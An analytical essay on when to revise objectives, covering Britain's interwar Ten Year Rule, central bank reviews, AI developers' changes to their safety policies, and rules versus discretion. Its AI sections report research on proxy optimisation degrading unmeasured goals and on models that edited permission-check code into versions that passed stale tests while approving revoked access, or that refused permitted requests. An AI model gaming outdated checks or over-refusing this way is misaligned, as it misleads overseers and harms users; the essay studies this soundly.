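As written, the procedure was careful. The annual review came early enough to affect the next year's budget. The third clause was a revision trigger, an event or measurement that obliges someone to reconsider an objective before its next scheduled review. Its threshold was low, since a department only had to doubt the assumption, not show that war was coming.

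But the secretary, Maurice Hankey, could only remind the Prime Minister, who decided what to do about the agenda. The assumption also had no end date, so its review default (what happens to an objective if a review reaches no decision) was to continue.

Arthur Balfour, a former Prime Minister, objected in the Committee that nobody could say at any given moment that war was impossible for the next ten years. He thought it most dangerous to suggest that Britain could be "nine and a half years away from preparedness". His objection holds even if the forecast is right, because a government with good reason to think war unlikely still needs to be able to prepare in the time between seeing a danger and having to fight.

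### A war that was always ten years away

Under the 1919 wording, the ten years ended in August 1929. If the services needed five years to prepare for a war, they would have had to start in August 1924 unless ministers extended the assumption, which they restated in various forms during the 1920s. A fixed date could have made Britain rearm unnecessarily, since it had no likely enemy in Europe in 1924, but ministers would at least have had to decide whether they still believed the forecast.

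Under the 1928 wording, the earliest war the services had to consider was always ten years away. In July 1928, that meant July 1938, and by June 1931 it meant June 1941. A service that needed five years to prepare always had five years to spare, so the time to start never came. Waiting another year also seemed harmless, because the services would still have ten years at the next review.

Each review had to predict events up to ten years away. With hindsight, the assumption was true until September 3, 1929, ten years before Britain entered the war. It therefore still held when the first annual review fell due in June 1929, but not a year later. No minister could have noticed the difference. In the German election of May 1928, Hitler's party had won only 12 of the 491 seats. Peden warns that it is easy to judge the policies of the 1920s unfairly in the light of later events, and blaming ministers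 for a wrong guess about 1939 would be an example.

### The reviews of 1929 to 1931

The main dispute was about Japan, and it had started well before 1928. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, expected Japan's growing population and lack of raw materials to drive it to expand in Asia and eventually to fight Britain. The Admiralty wanted 70 cruisers, larger stocks of oil and bases in the Pacific. According to Maurer (2012), Churchill told the Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, that he did not believe there was "the slightest chance" of war with Japan in their lifetime.

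Churchill had sensible reasons for thinking war with Japan unlikely. Japan was too far away to threaten Britain itself, and an attack would probably bring the United States into the war. He thought Japan might take the risk only if Britain was already in trouble with another great power. Japan attacked in roughly those circumstances in December 1941, when Germany controlled most of Europe. His forecast about Japan therefore depended on his forecast about Germany.

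*The making of imperial defence policy in Britain, 1926-1934* (Babij, 2003) describes the Treasury's opposition to preparing for a Japanese threat as constant throughout these years. Other dangers were fading. A scare about Communist expansion in China and Afghanistan had passed by 1928, and the London Naval Conference of 1930 settled a dispute with the United States over shipbuilding. The first two annual reviews therefore came when much of the news was good, and the rule survived both. A Labour government under Ramsay MacDonald had also taken office in June 1929, when the first review was due.

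The rule faced a more serious challenge in 1931. In April, Sir Frederick Field, the head of the navy, reported to the Committee that the fleet had become too weak to protect British trade in a war and that no port in the Empire had adequate defences. He blamed the rule and the demand for economy. MacDonald wanted to abolish the rule because he thought the international situation no longer justified it. Arthur Henderson, the Foreign Secretary, strongly opposed him, and the rule stayed in force.

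Henderson was to preside over the World Disarmament Conference, due to open in February 1932. He probably saw that Britain would find it harder to argue for disarmament there if it had just announced that it no longer ruled out a major war. The rule had begun as a way to save money, but by 1931 giving it up would also have made diplomacy harder.

Nobody had forgotten the assumption, so the reminder was working, but the rule continued unless the government agreed to end it. Henderson could therefore prevail even though Field had supplied evidence against the assumption and the Prime Minister wanted to change it. Ministers also had some reason to discount the navy's warnings, since the navy would get more money if they believed them. The Treasury had an interest in spending less, and the procedure provided no neutral judge between the two.

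### Cancellation without rearmament

In September 1931, the Japanese army invaded Manchuria, and in January 1932, Japanese forces attacked Shanghai, where British companies had large investments. Babij writes that these attacks showed that Britain could not meet a threat in the Far East. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three services, pressed for an end to the rule, and the Cabinet dropped it on March 23, 1932. Since 1928, departments had been required to ask for an early review in doubtful circumstances, but six months passed after the invasion of Manchuria before the Cabinet dropped the rule.

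The Cabinet added that its decision did not justify higher spending "without regard to the very serious financial and economic situation". The Cabinet had dropped the forecast but kept the limit on spending. Hansard (1932), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that two weeks earlier the minister responsible for the navy had presented a budget of £50.5 million, £1.1 million less than the year before. It also shows that in July the government was still proposing international cuts in the size of armies.

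Published figures for defence spending differ, especially for the early 1920s. For example, International School History's *The Ten Year Rule* gives £115 million for 1921–22, which looks too low because the army alone spent £95 million. The table uses the figures from *Interwar*, in millions of pounds.

| Financial year, April to March | Army | All three services | Events during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
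| 1925–26 | 44.3 | 119.4 | |
| 1927–28 | 44.2 | 117.4 | |
| 1928–29 | 40.5 | 113.5 | The ten years begin to restart at every date |
| 1929–30 | 40.5 | 113.0 | The Great Depression begins |
| 1931–32 | 38.5 | 107.3 | Japan invades Manchuria; the Cabinet cancels the rule |
| 1932–33 | 35.9 | 103.0 | Hitler comes to power |
| 1934–35 | 39.7 | 113.9 | |
| 1935–36 | 44.6 | 136.9 | The Cabinet approves full rearmament |
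| 1938–39 | 121.4 | 382.5 | Germany occupies the Sudetenland |

Spending was lowest in the year after the cancellation and did not pass its 1927–28 level until 1935–36. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, the next chapter of the official history of war production, gives several reasons. Until 1935, international disarmament was a popular hope and an aim of British foreign policy. The Treasury believed that large increases in spending would endanger the recovery from the depression, and ministers did not want military orders to disrupt ordinary industry.

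Gibbs adds that the government began by trying to complete its old plans. In November 1933, it set up a committee to find out what the forces lacked, but the committee measured the gaps against programmes from the 1920s. The air force's target of 52 squadrons for home defence dated from 1923, and the navy's standard, a fleet equal to any other in the world, dated from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Gibbs argues that the changes abroad that had prompted the inquiry had already made these programmes out of date.

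Ministers had cancelled the Ten Year Rule but kept the objectives that depended on it. They waited until late July 1935 to tell their advisers to work out what the forces would need by early 1939. The Cabinet approved the resulting programme in February 1936, nearly four years after it dropped the rule.

### How much the rule was to blame

Gibbs attributes the gaps in Britain's defences in 1933 to the rule, the view of foreign affairs that had made it acceptable, and the shortage of money after the war and during the depression. Other historians think the rule has received too much of the blame. Ferris (1989) points out in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26* that Churchill cut defence budgets much less between 1925 and 1929 than governments did before and after him, and that he cut proposed programmes rather than existing forces.

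Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, accepts that the Treasury used the rule to control defence spending from 1925 to 1932 but argues that even in the 1920s its effect was more modest than most historians have thought. Bell also notes that Churchill did not start the rule in 1919 and had left office before the depression.

The spending figures mostly support Ferris and Bell. *Interwar* links the fall in army spending in 1928–29 to the new version of the rule, but that financial year had begun in April 1928, three months before the Committee met. The first budget the services could prepare under the new wording was for 1929–30, when total spending fell by less than 0.5%. Over the next three years, it fell by about 9% as the depression reduced tax revenue.

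The pressure to cut spending did not depend on any view about war. In 1931, the May Committee, which the government had appointed to find savings, proposed moving all servicemen to the rates of pay introduced in 1925. USI Journal (1931), a military journal published in India, puts the expected saving at £2.2 million a year, far more than the services saved in the first budget under the 1928 wording.

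Disarmament probably explains part of the fall in naval spending. Spending on new warships fell from £8.5 million in the year ending March 1929 to £5.0 million two years later. In that time, the government cancelled part of its shipbuilding programme and signed the London Naval Treaty. Spending on the air force's equipment rose over the same period, from £7.1 million to £8.9 million. The rule applied equally to both services, so it cannot explain this difference on its own. *Introductory* notes that Britain built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, so the treaty is not a complete explanation either.

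Public opinion also held spending down. Gibbs argues that the British could justify the First World War to themselves only as a war to end war, so they did not want to think about how another might start. Most ministers felt the same way. Even without the rule, they would have found it hard to ask voters to pay for rearmament in 1930.

Total spending, however, may not show the rule's most damaging effect. Babij finds that the services met the Depression's cuts largely by reducing their war reserves and capacity to mobilise. The rule made this a sensible choice, because a service that expects ten years of peace has time to replace its reserves. According to *Interwar*, Churchill had meant the 1928 version to hold back mass production while the services kept developing new ideas.

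The army had little money even for development. It spent about £2 million a year on weapons and stores in the decade to 1933, and 304 of its 375 tanks were officially obsolete in 1936. Britain had at least four major armament firms in 1913 but only one in 1934. The Ten Year Rule was only partly responsible, since the end of the First World War had already removed most of the demand for weapons. Replacing the lost factories and skilled workers took longer than restoring the budget, which slowed rearmament once the money came.

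The assumption was false for about two and a half years, from September 1929 to March 1932, when the depression would probably have prevented much rearmament anyway. The government then took nearly four more years, until February 1936, to approve a programme for the new situation. In December 1938, the Cabinet Secretary saw little wrong with the scale of Britain's preparations but wished it had started rearming "a year earlier". A year before the February 1936 decision would have been early 1935, almost three years after the rule ended.

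## How to schedule the revision of an objective

The Ten Year Rule came up for review every year but stayed in force unless ministers agreed to end it. A revision scheme has to settle how often people will review an objective, which events require an earlier review, who decides, what evidence counts, and what happens if the review ends without a decision.

| Part | One choice | How it fails | Another choice | How it fails |
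|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | Short | Reviewers rush or go through the motions | Long | The objective does harm for years before anyone looks |
| Revision trigger | A measured threshold | It misses dangers nobody thought to measure | Someone's judgement | People who benefit from the objective keep quiet |
| Review default | Continue | Deadlock preserves a bad objective | Lapse | Deadlock removes a good one |
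| Who decides | Those who pursue the objective | They judge their own work | Outsiders | They know less and may have rival interests |
| Evidence | The past record | It comes from the old conditions | New tests and forecasts | They cover only what someone imagined |

Anthropic found a short interval hard to keep. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models, originally required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late and that the extra time improved the tests. In October 2024, the company extended the interval to six months. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but it also means that a model can change for twice as long between them.

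Frequent reviews may also achieve little. Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, a commentary on AI law, notes that nine US agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Frazier takes the second figure as a sign that most rules need reform. But agencies may have chosen to review the rules they already wanted to change, and a clarification can be a very small change. Joseph Aldy of the Harvard Kennedy School, whom Frazier cites, recommends that agencies publish a plan for reassessing an important rule when they issue it. Later reviewers would also learn from such a plan what conditions the agency had in mind.

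### How often to update an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a formal reason for revising objectives. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can name only J < L of them in the objective. The person's true utility U rises with every attribute. A cost function C also rises with every attribute, and because resources are limited, only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. A robot changes the world step by step to increase a proxy utility, which depends only on the named attributes. Eventually, it can raise the named attributes only by lowering the others.

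The paper's example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is very hard to measure. Whichever two of these attributes the designers included in the proxy objective, the system eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

A simpler version, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows why. Suppose a home page has 64 slots, divided among items that serve each of the four attributes. Each attribute is worth log₂ of its number of slots, so every doubling adds one point. True utility is the sum of all four, while the proxy counts only revenue and quality. (A quarter of a slot is an item that appears a quarter of the time.)

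| Slots each for revenue and quality | Slots each for diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 4.0 | 13.6 |
| 16 | 16 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 24 | 8 | 9.2 | 15.2 |
| 30 | 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 31 | 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 31.75 | 0.25 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

At first the proxy is a good one, because revenue and quality have few slots and an extra slot does more good there than elsewhere. Once all four have 16 slots, the same proxy starts to do harm, even though only the page has changed, and the system itself rearranged it. From then on, the proxy's value slowly approaches 10 while true utility falls without limit.

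Theorem 2 of the paper gives the exact condition for this. For every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse. Provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level if and only if this condition holds. A rule that reserved eight slots each for diversity and well-being would limit how far they could fall, and the system would stop at a utility of 15.2, which is still better than where it began.

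Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Inspections alone guarantee nothing, because the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one before the first inspection, so the safest plan is to switch it off immediately. They therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only as far as it must to raise the named ones.

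If the robot is efficient, the person can do well by naming the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, the extra utility per unit of resource. On the home page, these are the attributes with the fewest slots. Theorem 3 shows that small changes that raise this proxy also raise true utility. When an omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as the named ones, the person has to change the proxy or stop the robot.

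How soon that happens depends on how fast the system works. Suppose it gives revenue and quality one more slot each per day. It reaches the best arrangement on day 12 and has undone all the gain by day 24. A weekly review would catch the problem on day 14, when true utility is still 15.95. If the system worked ten times as fast, it would undo the gain in less than two and a half days, and a weekly review would come too late. The restart formula for learning programs ties the interval between restarts to how fast the world changes. Here, the interval between reviews also depends on how fast the system changes the world, so a company that speeds up its system should review the objective more often even if nothing else is different.

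The theorem also assumes that, at each review, the person sees the complete state of the world, knows which attributes now matter most, and writes a proxy that values them correctly. It further assumes that the robot accepts every update and that the person's true utility never changes. But designers usually leave an attribute out because they can't measure it. If they couldn't measure community well-being when they wrote the proxy, they will probably struggle to notice its decline at the review.

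The guarantee also covers only improvement, not reaching the best arrangement. If three attributes have 10 slots each and the fourth has 34, a person who can name two attributes is not guaranteed any further improvement, although moving slots away from the fourth would help. To be sure of reaching the best arrangement, the person has to name the most and least sensitive attributes each time, and the robot has to leave all the others unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both requirements are hard to meet, and leave limits on human rationality to future work.

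### Two central banks with five-year reviews

The Bank of Canada sets interest rates independently, but its inflation target comes from a five-year agreement with the government. In the review that ended in 2026, the Bank's researchers studied how to respond to more frequent supply shocks, how to measure underlying inflation and how housing costs affect it, according to *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework*. On November 5, the Bank and the government announced that they would keep the target of 2%, the midpoint of a 1% to 3% range. The new agreement runs from January 2027 to December 2031 and won't continue after that unless they renew it.

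The Bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, had already ruled out changing the 2% target, according to Advisor.ca's *Bank of Canada inflation target won’t change in 2026 mandate review*. The Canadian Press' *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026) reports that inflation had also reached 3.1% in September and that the Bank had just raised its interest rate for the first time in more than three years. Raising the target at that moment might have looked like giving up on controlling inflation. The review therefore mainly tested the Bank's methods, and the renewal is only weak evidence that 2% is the best number.

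The methods did need testing. *Consulting with Canadians on the monetary policy framework* explains that inflation stayed around 2% in the 25 years before the pandemic, but that the shocks came mostly from demand. Supply shocks were small or brief. This record has the same weakness as the airlines' record of peaceful hijackings, in that the long run of success came mostly from one kind of situation. Monetary policy also can't do everything alone. In the 2021 renewal, the Bank of Canada and the government acknowledged joint responsibility for reaching the target and promoting employment (Bank of Canada, 2021).

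The US Federal Reserve also reviews its framework about every five years, but it decides the outcome itself, within a mandate from Congress to pursue stable prices and maximum employment. In August 2020, after inflation had mostly stayed below its 2% target for years, the Fed announced that it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time after such periods. It also said it would respond to shortfalls in employment, whereas it had previously spoken of deviations in either direction. Both changes suited a period when inflation was usually too low.

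Within a year, inflation was too high. US consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, and the Fed did not start raising interest rates until March 2022. In August 2025, it dropped its plan to let inflation overshoot and the wording about employment shortfalls, but kept the 2% target.

Economists disagree about how much the 2020 framework contributed to the delay. Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn argued in 2023 that it played a part, along with the Fed's related promise to keep rates near zero until employment had recovered and inflation was on course to exceed 2% for a while. Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Fed, said in 2025 that the planned overshoot had proved irrelevant, because the inflation that came was neither intentional nor moderate.

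Canada is a rough comparison. Its central bank had not planned to let inflation overshoot its target, yet it started raising rates only two weeks before the Fed, and consumer prices there rose 8.1% in the year to June 2022. This suggests that the Fed's framework mattered less than a mistaken forecast both banks shared. The comparison does not rule out the Fed's promise about interest rates as a cause, since the Bank of Canada had made a similar one.

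A slow review is less dangerous when the objective leaves room for judgement. The Fed's next review came on schedule, three years after inflation peaked, but the wait did less harm than it might have because the framework left the Fed free to raise rates once inflation was too high.

### Old scores after a revision

After a revision, people still have records made under the old standard. When British ministers looked for gaps in their forces in 1933, they measured those forces against programmes from the 1920s. Software that improves its own code can automatically make the same mistake of measuring against an old standard.

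In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check whether a request has permission, usually to make them more efficient. The software tested each version and archived it with its score. One more efficient version stored each permission and checked it again only when the version number of the user's digital pass changed. It passed all the tests. Then the researchers introduced delegated permissions, which somebody else can withdraw without changing that number. The more efficient version kept approving requests after their permission had been withdrawn, while the original program, which checked every request, was still correct.

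In one experiment with 72 runs, 22 of the 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe after the change. Programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted requests instead, and those written by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. A second experiment placed the task inside existing software for evolving programs. In 22 of its 48 runs, choosing by old scores kept an unsafe program in use, although the archive in each of those 22 runs already contained a correct one.

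The researchers then continued the same 48 runs with and without updating the scores. They also tested the results on combinations of events that had not been used in the selection.

| Selection after 60 edits | Unsafe on the updated tests | Fully correct | Unsafe on new combinations | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By old scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| By refreshed scores | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

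Re-scoring often helped before anyone wrote new code, because the correct program already existed. In a further 24 runs with Casbin, a real permission engine, selecting by the old scores picked 12 unsafe programs, and selecting by the new scores picked none. Re-testing the program in use removed the unsafe programs on the updated tests, but re-testing only the version that the editor would revise next left just as many unsafe programs running.

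Even a failed test did not always stop an unsafe program. Each language model proposed two replacements for each of 42 failed programs. Both replacements also failed in six cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and eight for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In all of these cases, keeping the current version when nothing passed left the unsafe program in use, while returning to the original program restored safety. Keeping the current version means that a review continues the program by default, which had the same effect here as it had on the Ten Year Rule.

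An old version is a safe fallback only if it passes the current tests. In another experiment, a change made every stored program incorrect, so the only safe choice was to pause until a new one passed. In the main long-run study, programs under full testing and tested rollback ended fully correct and still saved more than 43% of running costs, not counting the cost of the tests.

The study used small tasks and supplied new tests when the rules changed, so it shows how to respond to a change that someone has already noticed and described. A company in that position should re-score its whole archive, including what it is running now, before it compares anything.

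### How AI developers revise their own rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. Anthropic publishes each new version, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect, but outsiders do not vote on the changes.

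The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used revision triggers. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause development if they were not ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

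Anthropic (2026) said that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available by the time longer studies finished. The company also said that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone.

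Part of Anthropic's argument in the policy is that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

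In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more emphasis on the old policy's design flaws. He says the rewrite was mainly meant to correct them, and that the old policy put pressure on the company's risk assessments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that crossing a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Any trigger has this weakness if the people who judge whether it has been met also bear the consequences.

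It can be hard to tell a correction from a retreat, as the removal of one threshold shows. The old policy required a detailed safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model had not reached this threshold but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, about a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which the company has since reworded twice. The timing looks suspicious, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and the new policy requires regular public risk reports whether or not a model crosses a threshold.

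Critics thought the change showed that the earlier commitments had never bound the company. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that nobody has committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The commenter recalled more than a dozen times when employees had called the policy binding. Others said that people had made career decisions because of it, or pointed out that those who weakened it stood to gain financially. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers concluded that safety commitments from any AI company are worthless.

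Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically, and was surprised that critics gave so few specific examples of promises people had relied on. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but wants people to judge a revision on its merits. Karnofsky thinks a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people who wrote it foresaw the future correctly, but otherwise gets in the way of doing what is right.

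Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without becoming more open. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

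Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting the company to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 and has kept. The policy therefore affected behaviour even though the company could change it at any time. But the company backed away from the most burdensome part before a model had tested it.

Some of the new commitments explicitly depend on rivals. If Anthropic has a model that could largely automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is under control. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match those safeguards. These commitments state their assumption about other actors, which the Common Strategy for hijackings never did. But Anthropic has to judge its rivals' progress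 and safeguards from outside, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so.

Anthropic now also sets public goals with target dates, and its *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the old wording when a goal changes. The company finished one goal early, an automated search for ways around its biological weapons filters. The search matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Ten days before another goal was due, the company moved the deadline from May 15 to September 30 to free staff for more urgent security work.

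A third goal was to update the public version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July 2026, the company changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text, which can come later. In October, it retired the goal but kept the 90-day plan. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks had found nothing that other reviews missed. That could be sensible, though the checks might still find something after the training methods change.

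OpenAI has also revised its rules. It first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024. A major revision in February 2025 put more weight on intellectual freedom, so that models would discuss controversial subjects instead of avoiding them. OpenAI says it will keep updating the document in response to experience and public comments. The reasons for the February revision had little to do with rivals, but OpenAI's separate framework for catastrophic risks, revised in April 2025, allows it to relax requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

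Google's change was simpler. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025, it removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its executives, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They said Google would still follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human rights groups objected that Google had replaced a specific ban with a general promise. Outsiders can easily check whether Google is keeping to a ban on weapons work, but they have to leave most of the checking to Google if it promises to weigh benefits against risks.

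### Commitments with an end date

A developer that expects to revise its rules could say from the start how long each one will last. Frazier proposes this for AI laws through sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. One reason is that old rules can stop making sense. For example, US truck drivers have to place warning triangles on the road when they stop, and a driverless truck might need to carry a person just to do that. Another is that opponents may accept a bold measure more readily if they know it will end. Frazier mainly wants to stop regulation from slowing useful AI, but the second reason applies equally to strict safety rules.

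Sunset clauses can also fail. Legislators may promise a serious review to win votes, and then renew the law without one. If the criteria for renewal are vague, companies can't tell whether to adapt to a law that may soon expire. Frazier suggests setting the criteria in advance and asking university researchers to assess the results. A sunrise clause delays the start of a law until the regulator has shown that it can enforce it.

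The best-known proposal for a temporary commitment by AI developers is an open letter from March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety procedures that independent experts would check. A short pause was easier to support than a permanent ban, although the major developers did not adopt it. Six months might have passed without any agreement on safety, and the letter included no test for whether developers were ready to resume.

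In October 2025, the same institute published a statement that replaced the date with conditions. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. These conditions keep the ban in place while the reasons for it last, but someone has to judge when the conditions are met. Anthropic's experience with its thresholds suggests this could be difficult, because experts may spend years unable to show either that a system is safe or that it is dangerous. The statement's ban would continue during those years, whereas a sunset clause would end it unless its supporters won a new vote.

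## When a fixed objective is worth keeping

The power to revise an objective can do harm, because other people act on how they expect it to be used. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, and the government says it will never pay for dams or levees to protect them. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are there, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees.

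Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In the example, the government's true goal never changes, it has the facts right, and it considers the whole future each time it decides. But by the time it decides, it can no longer affect the choices that people made in anticipation of its decision. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that complaints about a greedy despot are no surprise, but that Kydland and Prescott found a problem that arises even when all households are identical.

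A fixed rule can work better than discretion, even though an official with discretion can always do whatever a good rule would require. According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, that flexibility had made discretion seem the better choice until 1977. Patents are an example of a rule's advantage. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. An official who decided each case on its merits would therefore never grant a patent, and inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

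### Why a central bank may do better with less choice

The main example in Kydland and Prescott's paper is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its usual level only when inflation is higher than people expected. The following numbers are illustrative and not from the paper. Suppose that unemployment is usually 5% and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point. Suppose also that society loses the square of the inflation rate, plus 8 for each point of unemployment above 5%, and gains 8 for each point below. If i is actual inflation and e is expected inflation, then

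loss = i² − 4(i − e)

Whatever people expect, this loss is smallest when i is 2.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 0 |
| 0% | 2% | 4% | −4 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 4 |
| 2% | 0% | 6% | 8 |

If people believe a central bank's promise of zero inflation, the bank can improve matters by breaking it, as in the second row. People who understand this expect 2% inflation from the start. The bank then delivers 2%, because zero inflation would now raise unemployment to 6%. The country ends up with the usual unemployment and 2% inflation. If a law forced the bank to keep inflation at zero, people would expect zero, and the country would have the usual unemployment without the inflation.

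Thomas Schelling had made a similar point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example, a kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but he would be free to break that promise once released, so the kidnapper may kill him. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to a crime of his own, which would give the kidnapper a way to punish him for talking. A firm's owner who ties a manager's bonus to sales in order to influence a rival also gains by giving up a choice.

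A government may keep its promises without a law, to protect its reputation. But Bordo and Kydland (1992) note in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* that the models where this works usually assume an endless future, and that keeping promises is only one of many possible outcomes in them. The case for commitment also depends on other people planning around the objective. If nobody has relied on a recommendation system's proxy objective staying the same, its designers can change it without disrupting anyone's plans.

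### Manipulation and drift

People who can revise an objective may do so for other purposes. In 1792, US law valued gold at 15 times its weight in silver. The market ratio soon rose to about 15.5, so gold coins, which the law undervalued, went out of use. In 1834 Congress raised the legal ratio to 16 rather than 15.5, which brought gold back and drove out silver. Bordo and Kydland ask whether this was a mistake or a deliberate policy. One historian they cite thinks President Andrew Jackson's supporters wanted gold coins to replace the notes of the Second Bank of the United States, which they were trying to discredit. Gold-producing states had also pressed for the change.

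When people accept that new information prompted a revision, they behave much as if the new rule had always been in place. The more they suspect another motive, the more they expect further changes. An honest revision can therefore reduce trust if outsiders cannot check the reasons for it, and AI developers faced this problem when they revised their safety rules. An AI system that accepts every correction has a related weakness, because someone who steals its developer's credentials can correct it too.

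Gradual drift doesn't require a bad motive. Suppose a mint removes 1% of the silver from its coins at each recoinage. Nobody will notice much difference between one coin and the next, but after 69 recoinages half the silver will be gone. Comparing each new coin with the original would reveal the loss long before then. Slowing revision is another protection. Before 1914, Sweden's parliament could change the laws on the country's gold currency only by passing the same decision twice, with an election in between. This gave voters a chance to stop a temporary majority, but it would also have delayed an urgent correction.

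### Rules with an escape clause

A rule can allow exceptions without giving up all its benefits. In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann described a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The penalty stops the government from interfering over small matters. When a shock is extreme, the banker gives way to avoid being overruled, so the power can have an effect even when the government doesn't use it.

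A simpler example shows the value of an escape clause. Suppose a shock x is equally likely to take any value from −3 to 3. A fixed rule cannot respond to the shock and results in a loss of x². Full discretion offsets every shock but always results in a loss of 4, as with the central bank that people expect to create inflation. With an escape clause, officials follow the fixed rule but can override it and accept a loss of 4 instead. They do so when x is above 2 or below −2, because following the rule would then result in a loss greater than 4.

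The average of x² over the whole range is 3, so the fixed rule is better than discretion. Two-thirds of the time, x is between −2 and 2, and the average loss is 4/3. With the override, the loss in the remaining third of cases is 4, so the overall average is 2/3 · 4/3 + 1/3 · 4, or about 2.2.

| Arrangement | Average loss, shocks from −3 to 3 | Average loss, shocks from −6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 3.0 | 12.0 |
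| Full discretion | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Fixed rule with an override costing 4 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

If the range of shocks doubles, the fixed rule goes from better than discretion to three times as bad as discretion. The escape clause limits the damage, but officials then use it two-thirds of the time.

The example leaves out how overrides affect what people expect. An override with no penalty amounts to full discretion, which has a loss of 4, yet the example would rank it best because it lets officials offset every shock. Expecting overrides weakens the commitment, and officials ignore this when they decide because the expectations have already formed. Suppose the weaker commitment adds a loss equal to k times the share of cases in which officials override the rule. The clause is then worse than the fixed rule for the smaller shocks if k is above about 2.3, and worse than full discretion for the larger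 shocks if k is above about 1.3.

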